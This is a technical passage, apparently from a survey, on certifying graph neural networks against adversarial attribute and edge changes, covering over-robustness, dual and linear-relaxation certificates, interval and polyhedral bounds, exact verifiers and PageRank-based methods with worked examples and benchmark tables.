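The choice of attack explains part of this. A GCN takes the neighbours' attributes as input but not their known labels, so it treats new neighbours that resemble the target as members of the target's class, while the Bayes classifier uses their true classes. Stronger attacks change the network's prediction sooner, which limits the measured over-robustness. Under Nettack, the GCN's over-robustness at K = 0.5 was 11.4%.

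Adding the missing labels helped. Label propagation starts from a matrix Y of known labels and repeatedly computes

F′ = α S F + (1 − α) Y

Here F holds the current class scores of every node, S is the adjacency matrix with each entry scaled according to how many links its two nodes have, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. Gosch and colleagues filled the rows of Y for unlabelled nodes with the network's predictions. This lowered the GCN's over-robustness at K = 0.5 from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy. Adding label propagation also often made networks harder to attack.

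Nobody knows the exact process that generated a real graph, so over-robustness can't be calculated for real graphs in the same way. Gosch and colleagues instead counted how many misleading links they could add to a paper in Cora-ML before a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that started with a single link, the median was more than ten added links, all to papers of one other class. They suspect that the most stable quarter of predictions is over-robust, and that the network's known weakness to attack probably comes from the least stable quarter. With label propagation, the most stable predictions changed after far fewer added links.

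Whether a prediction should stay the same when a node gains new edges depends on what those edges mean. Suppose someone takes over an honest user's account and starts contacting other fraudsters. The account's true class has changed, and its new links are good evidence of that. Gosch and colleagues have this case in mind when they recommend label propagation as a defence. But a fraudster may also link to honest users to look honest. The fraudster's true class stays the same, so the defender wants the prediction to stay the same. The Bayes classifier would get this case wrong, because it assumes that every edge came from the process that generates the graph. Over-robustness measures whether a classifier follows the evidence in the graph, which is what a defender wants only if most of that evidence is genuine.

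### The case for fixed budgets

Fixed budgets are easy to check because anyone can count the differences between two graphs and see whether they are within the budget, without a model of the true labels. A reference classifier that supplied those labels for a real graph would have to be more reliable than the network under test, and a defender who had one could use it instead of that network.

If a proof shows that a prediction stays the same on every graph within a fixed budget, it covers all the truly adversarial graphs among them, but also graphs for which the prediction should have changed. At K = 1, a classifier that keeps its prediction under any three edge changes is wrong on 47% of the graphs that Gosch and colleagues built with three new links. A failed certificate is also harder to interpret, because the only graph within the budget that changes the prediction may be one for which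 it should change.

Gosch and colleagues also found that, when the attack was strong, ranking models by ordinary robustness gave the same order as ranking them by robustness to only those changes that preserve the right answer. With weak attacks, the two rankings could differ considerably.

In theory, robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Gosch and colleagues prove that the Bayes classifier is the best solution for a newly added node when training minimises ordinary errors, adversarial examples and over-robust examples together. This is not very surprising, because the Bayes classifier defines the right answer both before and after the change. The proof does not show whether an ordinary graph neural network can represent that classifier.

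The artificial graphs have only two classes and lack the large hubs of many real networks, so the percentages measured on them do not transfer directly to Cora. They still give a good reason to compare an edge budget with the target's number of links, because three changed edges can replace the whole neighbourhood of a node with two links but barely alter that of a node with a hundred.

### The structure-blind baseline

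Edge changes never alter the structure-blind baseline's predictions, because it doesn't use the edges. In the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, this baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary fully connected network. Robustness means little by itself, because a robust classifier can still be inaccurate. On the artificial graphs with K = 0.1, no structure-blind classifier can exceed 50.8% accuracy, which is barely better than chance.

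Certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose prediction is both correct and provably stable, accounts for this. Under edge changes, the MLP's certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at every budget. In their work on poisoning, Gosch and colleagues therefore treat any certified accuracy below the MLP's as trivial. A defender with such a model could get a better guarantee by discarding the edges and using the MLP.

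The table gives ordinary accuracies from the same work for models trained on the labels of 30% of the nodes. APPNP is a graph neural network that classifies each node by its attributes, then spreads the results along the edges.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

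On Cora-ML, the GCN's accuracy is 78.8% and the MLP's is 74.0%, so a certificate would have to cover 94% of the GCN's correct predictions to match the MLP. For APPNP, 87% would be enough. On CiteSeer, the GCN is less accurate than the MLP even before any attack, so no structure certificate could make it preferable to the MLP. PGNNCert, an earlier poisoning certificate, also fails this comparison because its certified accuracy against edge changes was below the MLP's on every graph tested.

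Changes to other nodes' attributes also cannot affect the MLP baseline's prediction, because the MLP doesn't use them. It is therefore also the standard of comparison for attacks that alter only the neighbours' attributes. If the attacker can alter the target's own attributes, the MLP's prediction can change, so the MLP needs its own robustness certificate.

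## How is a node certified when its neighbours' attributes may change?

On the six-node graph, we can certify t by sorting the nodes by weight. The worst single flip, at t itself, lowers t's score of 1 by 6/9, so t keeps its class under any single flip. The two worst flips lower the score by 6/9 + 4/9 = 10/9, which is more than 1, so t has no certificate for two flips.

A method that covered only changes to t's own value would still have certified t at any budget, because t has a single value and flipping it leaves a score of 1/3. The neighbours do protect t to some extent, since a baseline that ignores the graph and classifies t by the sign of t's own value changes its answer after one flip.

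Sorting no longer works once there is a ReLU between the two rounds. Zügner and Günnemann published the first certificate for this case, assuming binary attributes and fixed edges. It builds on an image method from *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017). Both methods find a weighted sum that never exceeds the true margin, then look for its worst case.

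### Cutting out the neighbourhood

The first step discards everything outside the receptive field. In a two-layer GCN, the last layer uses only t's row of Â, with the columns for t and its direct neighbours. The first layer uses the rows for those same nodes, with the columns for all nodes within two links of t. On the six-node graph, this reduces the full 6 × 6 matrix to a 1 × 3 slice for the last layer and a 3 × 5 slice for the first, which exclude node e. Zügner and Günnemann compute Â for the whole graph before slicing it, so the weights still reflect all of each node's links, including those that lead out of the neighbourhood.

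What remains is a small network with a single output, the class scores of t. The task is to find its smallest margin:

m(y*, y) = minimum of f_t(X′)_y* − f_t(X′)_y over all allowed X′

Here y* is the current class, y is a rival class, and X′ is a changed version of the neighbourhood's attributes that stays within the global budget Q and the local budget q. Wong and Kolter minimise the same difference over a single image whose pixels may each change by up to ε, and they don't need to cut the input down first.

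This minimum is hard to find because the attributes can only be 0 or 1, so a search cannot move smoothly from one candidate to the next. The ReLUs also make the margin a non-convex function of the attributes, so a search can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

Let ĥ be the number that enters a ReLU and h the number that leaves it. Suppose we know that ĥ stays between a lower limit R and an upper limit S whatever the attacker does. If R is at least 0, the ReLU always passes its input on, so h = ĥ. If S is at most 0, h is always 0. Only when R is negative and S positive is the behaviour unsettled. In that case, both methods replace the equation h = max(0, ĥ) with three inequalities:

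h ≥ 0

h ≥ ĥ

h ≤ S(ĥ − R)/(S − R)

Together they form a triangle whose two lower edges are the true ReLU. The solver may pick any h inside the triangle, including values the real network never produces. This extra freedom can only lower the minimum, so a positive minimum still proves the node is robust.

The triangle shrinks as R and S move closer together, so the certificate depends heavily on good limits. In the first layer of an image classifier, every pixel may move by ε, and the limits are the original value of ĥ plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a graph, the limits have to account for changes at several nodes that share one budget. Flipping attribute d at node n changes the jth hidden value at node m by

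Â_mn · W_dj

up or down, depending on the sign of the weight and on whether the attribute is now 0 or 1. To get S, Zügner and Günnemann take the q flips at each neighbour that raise the hidden value most, with m counted among its own neighbours. They pool these flips and add the Q largest increases to the original value. R comes from the Q largest decreases. They prove that no tighter limits exist for this layer, because some allowed set of flips reaches each limit exactly.

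On the six-node graph, the value at a after one round is (c + a + t)/3 = 1, and a flip at any of the three nodes lowers it by 2/3. With a budget of one flip, R is 1/3, so a ReLU at a would be settled. With two flips, R is −1/3 and the ReLU is unsettled. If the limit allowed for a flip only in a's own value, it would stay at 1/3 and the ReLU would wrongly be classed as settled.

Networks with more layers need limits for the later hidden values too. Zügner and Günnemann compute them by combining the limits at the neighbours:

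S_new = Â (S W₊ − R W₋)

W₊ holds the positive weights and W₋ the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The limits become loose here because each neighbour's limit assumes that the attacker spent the whole budget on that neighbour, so the calculation can count the same Q flips several times. Wong and Kolter get tighter limits at every layer by carrying linear bounds back to the input image, and Zügner and Günnemann left a graph version for later work. The standard two-layer GCN has only one hidden layer, so it does not have this problem.

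### The dual as a backward pass

With the ReLUs relaxed and the attributes allowed to take fractional values, finding the minimum becomes a linear program, meaning that the objective and all constraints are linear. Standard solvers can handle it, but running one for every node and every rival class is slow. Every minimisation linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A defender can therefore use a sensible feasible guess instead of solving the dual, and the bound is still valid.

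Wong and Kolter showed that the dual for an image classifier looks almost exactly like backpropagation, the backward pass that computes derivatives during training. The graph version carries a matrix C of coefficients, with one row per node, backwards through the network:

1. Start at t with +1 for the current class and −1 for the rival.
2. To pass back through a layer, compute Âᵀ C Wᵀ, where the raised T means that rows and columns change places.
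3. At each ReLU, multiply the coefficient by 0 if the ReLU is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by S/(S − R) if it is unsettled. If it is unsettled and the coefficient is negative, also subtract a constant from the bound, because the upper edge of the triangle does not pass through zero.
4. At the input, read off one coefficient for every attribute of every node in the neighbourhood.

The image version also uses the transposed weights Wᵀ. The graph version also multiplies by Âᵀ, which spreads the coefficients from each node to its neighbours. On the six-node graph without ReLUs, the backward pass starts with a coefficient of 1 at t. After one step, a, t and b have 1/3 each. After another, c, a, t, b and d have 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which are their weights in the score of t.

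The result is a weighted sum of the attributes that never exceeds the true margin, so sorting works again. In the image version, every pixel can move against the defender at once, and the worst case subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. On a graph, an attribute can do harm in only one direction. Turning a 1 into a 0 lowers the sum if the coefficient is positive, and turning a 0 into a 1 lowers it if the coefficient is negative. The drop equals the size of the coefficient, and all other flips have a drop of zero. The bound is then

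margin ≥ weighted sum at the unchanged attributes − the Q largest drops, with at most q from any one node

The dual has one extra variable for the global budget and one for each node's local budget. Zügner and Günnemann prove that sorting the drops gives their best values. The factor S/(S − R) for unsettled ReLUs is a default taken from Wong and Kolter. When the coefficient is positive, any factor between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a defender can spend extra computation searching for a better one. With the default, computing the bounds for all classes takes about as much computation as running the sliced network once per class.

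### Why the worst case uses whole flips

The linear program lets an attribute take any value between 0 and 1, although a word is either present in a paper or absent. It also limits the total size of the changes instead of their number. For a fixed choice of ReLU factors, neither relaxation weakens the bound. The bound is a weighted sum, so an attacker can always achieve the worst case with whole flips, by choosing those that lower the bound most.

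When the ReLU factors are also chosen optimally, the optimum need not be binary, so allowing fractions can lower the minimum. This contradicts a stronger theorem stated by Zügner and Günnemann, and the six-node graph provides a counterexample. Suppose a ReLU follows the first round, so that the score of t is the mean of the ReLU outputs at a, t and b. The rival class has a constant score of 1/18, and the attacker has two flips.

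The best real attack flips t and a. The ReLU inputs at a, t and b are then −1/3, −1/3 and 1/3, and the outputs are 0, 0 and 1/3. The mean output is 1/9, so the margin is 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18 and t keeps its class. A fractional attack can flip t fully and move a and b halfway, to 0. The ReLU inputs are then 0, −1/3 and 0, so all three outputs are 0 and the margin is −1/18. The linear program therefore fails to certify t, although no real attack succeeds.

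The certificates remain valid because the fractional attacks include all the real ones. At worst, the relaxation leaves a robust node uncertified. When Zügner and Günnemann optimised the factors in their experiments, the lower bound was exact for most nodes, because it equalled the margin under an actual attack. Using the default factors instead lowered the largest certifiable Q by an average of 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed.

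The same calculation also produces a candidate attack, which consists of the Q flips with the largest drops. These flips are an allowed change, so if they change the exact network's prediction, the node is provably not robust. If the lower bound is not positive and the candidate attack fails, the node stays undecided. This happens in the ReLU example at Q = 2. R is −1/3 and S is 1 at all three nodes, so the default factor is 3/4 and the bound on the margin is 3/4 × (−1/9) − 1/18 = −5/36. The candidate attack flips t and one of its neighbours and leaves a margin of 1/18.

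### How many nodes the method certifies

Zügner and Günnemann tested GCNs with two rounds of message passing and 32 hidden values per node, trained on the labels of 10% of the nodes. The table gives the certified ratio for a budget of 12 flips across the neighbourhood, before and after robust training that uses the certificate. Accuracy is measured on the unlabelled nodes.

| Graph | Certified, standard training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust |
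|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

After standard training, most predictions on Citeseer and PubMed had no certificate against twelve flips, a small number compared with the hundreds or thousands of attributes each paper has. Many of these predictions were actually vulnerable. On Citeseer, the candidate attacks changed the predictions of about two thirds of the nodes, and roughly a sixth were undecided, meaning they were neither certified nor successfully attacked. On Cora-ML, the attacks succeeded for about a quarter of the nodes, and about a fifth were undecided. The undecided share never exceeded 30% on any of the three graphs at any budget.

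Part of the undecided share arose because the original code missed some successful attacks, a flaw that Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) found and corrected in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*. Averaged over budgets from 1 to 50 flips, the correction lowered the undecided share from about 7% to 4% on Citeseer, 12% to 9% on Cora-ML and 19% to 12% on PubMed.

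The most robust nodes had a medium number of links and neighbours mostly in their own class. Neighbours in the same class probably push a node's scores in the same direction, so its margin is large before any attack.

These percentages count stable predictions whether or not they are correct. On Citeseer after robust training, the network correctly classified 71% of all nodes, labelled and unlabelled, but 76% had a certificate. At least 5% of the nodes therefore had a prediction that was provably stable but wrong.

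### Training a network to be certifiable

Every step in computing the bound is differentiable, so the bound can be part of the training loss. Wong and Kolter trained image classifiers by replacing the ordinary class scores in the loss with worst-case bounds on those scores. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this gave a network that provably misclassifies fewer than 5.8% of the test images when every pixel may change by up to 0.1.

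Zügner and Günnemann saw two problems with using the same loss on a graph. It keeps rewarding larger worst-case margins without limit, which makes a network overconfident. It also needs correct labels, and 90% of the nodes they wanted to certify had none. They proposed a loss that stops once the margin is large enough. If g_k is the certified lower bound on the margin between a node's class and a rival k, the node adds

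sum of max(0, M − g_k) over all rivals k

to the ordinary loss. Once the certified margin reaches M against every rival, this term is zero.

For labelled nodes, they set M to ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. With two classes, this means a probability of at least 90% for the correct class in the worst case. For unlabelled nodes, they used the network's own prediction as the label and set M to ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. The low target matters because many of those predictions are wrong, and the network should not assign very high probabilities to them. They trained first on the labelled nodes alone and then on all nodes.

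The unlabelled nodes accounted for much of the gain on two of the graphs. The next table gives the certified ratio at Q = 12 for each training method.

| Training | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 54% | 15% |
| Worst-case loss as for images, labelled nodes | 58% | 77% | 62% |
| Limited margin, labelled nodes | 54% | 74% | 62% |
| Limited margin, all nodes | 76% | 91% | 63% |

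On PubMed, adding the unlabelled nodes made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern and suggest that a tenth of PubMed's 19,717 nodes is enough to bring the network close to its limit.

An image classifier is usually tested on images that were not used in training. Here the unlabelled nodes were part of the training graph, and training raised the certified margins of the same nodes that are counted in the table. The 76% and 91% therefore apply to a fixed graph that the defender already has, and results might be worse for new nodes.

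Robust training reduced accuracy only slightly. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 99% to 90% on the labelled nodes and stayed at 86% on the unlabelled nodes. Zügner and Günnemann take this as a sign that robust training can improve generalisation, but the gap narrowed only because accuracy on the labelled nodes fell. Larger training budgets reduced accuracy more. On Citeseer, raising the budget from 12 to 48 flips lowered training accuracy from 99% to 87% and test accuracy from 68% to 66%. For each budget tested on Cora-ML, the network trained for that budget had the highest certified ratio.

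The exact percentages depend on the training run. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with the limited margin and the unlabelled nodes, they certified 82% of PubMed's nodes at 12 flips instead of 63%, with an accuracy of 84% instead of 86%. Their results for Citeseer and Cora-ML, 78% and 92%, were close to the originals.

### Intervals and linear expressions

Later work applies abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to the problem. The technique runs a program once on a simple description that covers all possible inputs, instead of running it on each one. The simplest description is an interval for each number.

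Liu, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks*, pass intervals forward through a GCN. They start at the output of the first layer, where they can add up the largest changes that a budget of Q flips can cause. For images, the intervals can start at the input, as ±ε around each pixel, but with attributes that are 0 or 1, every input interval would run from 0 to 1 and cover every possible graph, whatever the budget. After the first layer, each node's interval is a weighted sum of its neighbours' intervals, and one pass handles the entire graph without slicing it.

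The interval method certified all of Cora-ML in less than a second, compared with 24 seconds for the dual method, and PubMed in 6 seconds instead of 90. But the average number of flips a node could provably withstand fell from 16.8 to 7.3 on Cora-ML and from 9.7 to 5.8 on PubMed. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to treating each hidden value independently. An interval records how far a value can move but not which flips move it, so the method can combine worst cases that no single set of flips produces.

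Chen and colleagues give an example with two linked nodes and one allowed flip. The score of the first class is r and the score of the second is p + r, where p and r are hidden values. Before any change, p is 1 and r is 1.5, so the second class wins by 2.5 to 1.5. One flip can move p within the range 0.5 to 1 and r within the range 1 to 2. Interval arithmetic puts the first score between 1 and 2 and the second between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so interval arithmetic gives no certificate. But both scores contain the same r, so the second always exceeds the first by p, which is at least 0.5.

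In the last layer, Liu and colleagues subtract the two classes' weights before taking intervals. Doing so would solve this small case, but it would not help when the same attribute affects several hidden values earlier in the network.

To keep track of such relations, Chen and colleagues store two linear expressions for every hidden value, one never above it and one never below it. Descriptions of this kind are usually called polyhedra, which are shapes bounded by linear inequalities. After l layers, the variables in these expressions are the original attributes of all nodes within l links. When two values depend on the same neighbour's attribute, its terms can cancel. At the output, sorting the coefficients again gives the worst flips.

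This is very close to the dual method, which also produces a linear lower bound in the attributes. The main difference is the line under an unsettled ReLU. The dual method's default is a line through zero with slope S/(S − R). Chen and colleagues use slope 1 if S is at least |R| and slope 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. A smaller area does not give a better bound for every node. In the six-node example with ReLUs and two flips, their rule gives slope 1 and a bound of −6/36, slightly worse than the −5/36 from the dual method's default.

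They ran all three methods on the networks that Zügner and Günnemann had trained in the standard way. The table gives the certified ratio for budgets of 1, 10 and 20 flips.

| Graph | Flips | Intervals | Dual | Linear expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1 | 75.8% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Citeseer | 10 | 2.1% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Citeseer | 20 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Cora-ML | 1 | 86.4% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
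| Cora-ML | 10 | 13.7% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Cora-ML | 20 | 1.3% | 26.6% | 27.2% |
| PubMed | 1 | 73.7% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| PubMed | 10 | 2.2% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| PubMed | 20 | 0.1% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The interval method loses most of its certificates as soon as the budget grows. Linear expressions are only slightly tighter than the dual method, beating it by less than one percentage point throughout. The linear and dual methods did not certify exactly the same nodes, so a defender can run both and keep every certificate that either finds.

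The new method's gain in speed over the dual method was larger, and its running time hardly rose with the budget. It took about three times as long on PubMed as on Citeseer, while the dual method took more than six times as long. Some of the speedup comes from an efficient implementation on graphics processors rather than from the bounds. The new bounds had no advantage in robust training. In twelve comparisons of certified ratio, training with the dual method was clearly better in three and similar in nine.

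### Exact answers for real-valued attributes

All these methods leave some nodes undecided. An exact verifier leaves none, because it searches until it finds an attack or proves that none exists. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents one called GNNev. It handles networks that combine the neighbours' values by sum, mean or maximum, while the methods above were designed for GCNs.

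GNNev encodes the question as a set of constraints and uses a general-purpose solver to check whether any allowed change lets a rival class score at least as high as the current one. The solver starts with only the last layer at t, where the incoming values may lie anywhere within limits computed in advance. If no rival can score that high even then, t is robust and the search ends. Otherwise GNNev adds the constraints for the layer before, which bring in the nodes one link further away, and runs the solver again. If a solution remains after all layers are included, it is a real attack.

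The order matters because many proofs may need only the inner part of the neighbourhood. In the worst case, the solver has to handle everything within k links, and the maximum number of variables grows with the square of the number of nodes in that range. The tests used three-layer networks, with a limit of 300 seconds for each node.

GNNev also uses a different kind of attribute budget. Each attribute of each node has its own range of real values, and any number of attributes may change within their ranges at once. This resembles the ε-ball for images, extended to every node in the neighbourhood. It suits data such as prices or account ages, for which counting flips makes little sense. But an attacker who can alter every node's value for one attribute is in some ways much stronger than one limited to twelve flips, so the results are not directly comparable with those for citation networks.

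Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska used GNNev to test 1,000 randomly chosen nodes from each of two fraud-detection graphs, built from Amazon and Yelp data. For networks that average over neighbours, letting a single attribute vary could change up to 75.8% of the predictions. One of the Amazon attributes is the length of a username, which a fraudster can choose freely. When only this attribute could change, to any value from 1 to 10, GNNev found successful attacks on 29.1% of the nodes.

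## What happens to the guarantee when edges can be added or removed?

The certificates for attribute changes all assume that the edges are fixed. They treat the entries of Â as known numbers, and most begin by discarding everything outside the target's neighbourhood. An attacker who can change edges can change both those numbers and which nodes belong to the neighbourhood.

On the six-node path, e is three links from t, so its value cannot affect t after two rounds. Suppose the attacker adds an edge between t and e. Node t now averages over four values instead of three, and its score becomes

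score of t = (4c + 7a + 15t + 7b + 8d + 7e)/48

Node e now has a weight of 7/48, the same as a and b each have. Because its value is −1, the score drops from 1 to 34/48. All the other weights also change. For example, the weight of c falls from 1/9 to 1/12. The weight of d rises from 1/9 to 1/6 because there is now a second route to d through e.

Edge changes also interact. In the original graph, deleting the edge between d and e does not affect t. Once t and e are linked, the same deletion lowers the score from 34/48 to 30/48, because e then averages over two values instead of three. Sorting by weight, which gave the worst case for attribute flips, therefore fails for edge changes even without a ReLU.

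We can still work out a certificate for this small graph. Once e has a link, e and every node linked to it average over at least two nodes, so none of them gives e more than half the weight in any round. Therefore e never has more than half the weight in the score of t. All other values are +1, so edge changes alone can never push the score below 0. The score reaches exactly 0 after four edits: adding the edge from t to e, and deleting those from a to t, from t to b and from d to e.

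### Which nodes can enter the receptive field

With fixed edges and k rounds of message passing, only nodes within k links of t can affect the prediction for t. If edges can be added, a single new edge can link any other node directly to t and bring it into the receptive field. An average paper in Cora has about 17 nodes within two links, but a certificate against one new citation has to account for all 2,708 nodes in the graph.

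In a two-layer network, even if a defender protects the target's own edges, an attacker can enlarge the field by linking a distant node to one of t's neighbours. To stop the field from growing, the defender would have to rule out new edges at every node within k − 1 links of t, because on any new path to t of at most k edges, the new edge closest to t ends at one of those nodes.

The budget still limits how much one edit can add to t's neighbourhood. In a two-layer network, a new edge from t to a node u adds only u and u's neighbours. But the attacker chooses u, so a proof has to hold for every u the attacker could choose. This problem doesn't arise in image classification, because no allowed change to one image can make another image's pixels part of the input.

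Deletion is much easier to handle because it can only lengthen or break paths, so the k-hop neighbourhood afterwards is always a subset of the original. On the six-node graph, every node within two hops of t has the value +1, so the score of t stays at 1 however many edges the attacker deletes.

In *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a GCN needs a neighbourhood boundary one hop further out, because deleting an edge in that extra hop can change an edge weight inside the original boundary.

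A certificate against edge deletions can also help against edges that an attacker has already added, though not against edges added later. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, assume that the attack has already happened and that the observed graph contains up to Q false edges. The clean graph is then one of the graphs that can be obtained by deleting up to Q edges. If no such deletion changes the prediction for t, the network would have given the same prediction on the clean graph.

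### Models based on personalised PageRank

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first certificate for graph neural networks under edge changes. It covers both insertion and deletion, but only for models in which edges play a simple role. The paper's main example, π-PPNP, first scores each node by its own attributes, as the closely related APPNP does, and then takes a weighted average of these scores over the whole graph.

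The weights come from personalised PageRank. Imagine a random walker who starts at t. At each step, the walker follows a random outgoing link with probability α and jumps back to t with probability 1 − α. The weight π_v is the share of time the walker spends at v in the long run. Let s_v be the score of t's current class minus the score of a rival class, computed from the attributes of v alone. Then

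margin of t = sum of π_v · s_v over all nodes v

An attacker limited to changing edges cannot affect s_v and can only steer the walker towards nodes where s_v is low. The walk has no fixed limit on its number of hops, so the receptive field contains every node that t can reach. With α = 0.85, the value used in the experiments, the walker takes 5.7 steps on average before jumping back.

Steering the walker is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices under chance. In each state, a decision-maker picks an action, collects a reward and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the action. Here the states are the nodes, and an action is a choice of outgoing links at a node. Ten changeable links at one node already give 2^10 = 1,024 possible actions. An algorithm called policy iteration finds the best ones without trying them all:

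1. Start with any allowed choice of links.
2. For every node v, compute x_v, the sum of s that a walk from v is expected to collect before it jumps back. These numbers solve a system of linear equations, x_v = s_v + α · (mean of x over the nodes that v links to).
3. At each node, compare the x of every possible link's far end with this mean. Adding a link to a node below the mean helps the attacker, and so does removing a link to a node above it. Apply the b_v most helpful changes to the node's original links, where b_v is its local budget.
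4. Return to step 2, and stop when the choice of links no longer changes.

The margin of t is then (1 − α) · x_t. For the six-node path, let s be each node's value, let every edge run in both directions, and set α to 1/2. Initially, x_t is 1.96, so the margin is 0.98. Suppose the attacker may change only one outgoing link of t. The nodes that t links to have x_a = 1.99 and x_b = 1.83, with a mean of 1.91. Node e has x_e = −0.31, far below the mean, so the best change is to add a link from t to e, which lowers the margin to 0.77. The next pass selects the same link, so the algorithm stops, and t keeps its class.

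This answer is exact when the attacker has only local budgets. Each node has its own budget, so changes at one node don't reduce the number allowed at another. The attacker's best links also don't depend on where the walk starts, so the same altered graph is the worst case for every target. One run for each ordered pair of classes therefore gives the answer for every node. Cora-ML has seven classes, so 42 runs are enough for its 2,995 nodes, even if the attacker can add a link between any two of them.

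A global budget makes the problem hard because all nodes share one limit on changes. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that it then includes the Link Building problem of choosing which k pages should link to a given page to raise its PageRank the most. Link Building is W[1]-hard, so under standard assumptions no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the number of pages, apart from a factor that depends only on k.

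They therefore relax the global budget. The exact version needs a counter for each link that is either 0 or 1. The relaxed version counts an edit at node i as only the fraction p_i/P_i of an edit, where p_i is how often the walker visits i and P_i is the highest value p_i can take under any allowed choice of links. If the walker visits i half as often as possible, an edit there counts as half an edit. The attacker can then make more changes than the real budget allows, so the result is a lower bound on the margin. The relaxed problem is a linear program whose size grows with the number of changeable links instead of exponentially.

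On random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes, the exact method took a few seconds when every edge could be deleted. The relaxed method's running time grew linearly with the number of edges. On the citation networks, many more nodes had a certificate when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them. Under local budgets, every node without a certificate is provably vulnerable. Lowering α made the predictions more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

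Two choices in these experiments favoured the defender. First, the attacker could not remove the edges of a spanning tree, a set of edges that keeps the graph connected, and in a sparse graph such a tree contains a large share of all edges. Second, the local budget, which caps the number of changes at each node, was max(d − 11 + s, 0) for a node with d edges, where s sets the strength of the attack. At s = 6, the attacker could change nothing at nodes with five or fewer edges, which include most papers in a citation network. At s = 10, the attacker could change all but one of a node's edges, unless more than one belonged to the spanning tree.

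Robust training also works when edges can be added or removed. On Citeseer, training with the worst-case margin at s = 10 raised the share of certified nodes by about 13%. It also raised the F1 score, a measure of prediction quality, from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss.

### Products of unknowns in a GCN

This approach does not carry over to a GCN, which applies a ReLU after averaging and then averages again, so the margin is no longer a weighted sum of fixed scores. The dual method from the previous section can handle the ReLUs, but only if Â is known. Here Â is unknown, and the second layer multiplies its entries by hidden values that also depend on Â.

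A product of two unknowns is difficult to minimise because it is not convex. Let x and z each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is 0 at x = 1, z = 0 and also at x = 0, z = 1, but it is 1/4 halfway between these two points. The standard linear relaxation replaces the product with a new variable w and keeps only the inequalities

w ≥ 0, w ≥ x + z − 1, w ≤ x, w ≤ z

At x = z = 1/2, these constraints allow any w from 0 to 1/2, although the true product is 1/4. The errors add up over the thousands of such products in a network.

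Zügner and Günnemann reduce the errors with branch and bound, which splits the range of a variable into parts, computes a bound for each part and splits again where the bound is too loose. In the small example, halving the range of x lowers the largest possible error from 1/4 to 1/8. Each step solves an ordinary linear program.

The method optimises over the entries of Â instead of the edges, because each entry depends nonlinearly on the edges through the degrees of its two nodes. The attacker's budget limits the range of each entry. On the six-node path under the GCN's scaling, the link between b and d has weight 1/√(3 · 3) = 1/3. If the attacker may delete one edge at each node, the weight can fall to 0, when that link is deleted, or rise to 1/√(2 · 2) = 1/2, when b and d each lose their other edge. The method lets the weight take any value between 0 and 1/2. Further constraints apply to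 each row of Â and to the whole matrix.

The search may need infinitely many steps to find the exact minimum, but a certificate depends only on the minimum's sign. On Cora-ML, about 80% of the searches ended within 50 steps. The prediction is provably stable if the lower bound rises above zero. If the upper bound falls below zero, the node remains undecided, because the minimum may come from a matrix Â that no real set of deletions produces, or from ReLU outputs that the real network never has. The method is therefore inexact, but Zügner and Günnemann report that it certified up to twice as many nodes as a linear relaxation without the splitting.

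They also report that changing a single edge can alter the predictions for up to 11% of the nodes. Ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked graphs to the training data, did not increase the number of certified nodes. Only the training method they had designed in 2019 against attribute changes helped consistently on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. Perhaps robustness to attribute changes and robustness to edge changes both depend on larger margins.

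### Exact encodings with 0/1 variables

Hojny and colleagues avoid the loose products by keeping each edge as a variable that can only be 0 or 1. They study networks that add up the neighbours' values without dividing by the number of links. Let A be 1 if the edge from u to v is present and 0 if it is not, and let the value h at u lie between L and U. The message m from u to v should equal A · h. Two pairs of linear inequalities enforce this exactly:

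L · A ≤ m ≤ U · A

h − U · (1 − A) ≤ m ≤ h − L · (1 − A)

The first pair forces m to be 0 when A is 0, and the second forces m to equal h when A is 1. A similar 0/1 variable replaces the triangle for each ReLU. The result is a mixed-integer program, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can find its exact answer by branch and bound, although this can take exponential time.

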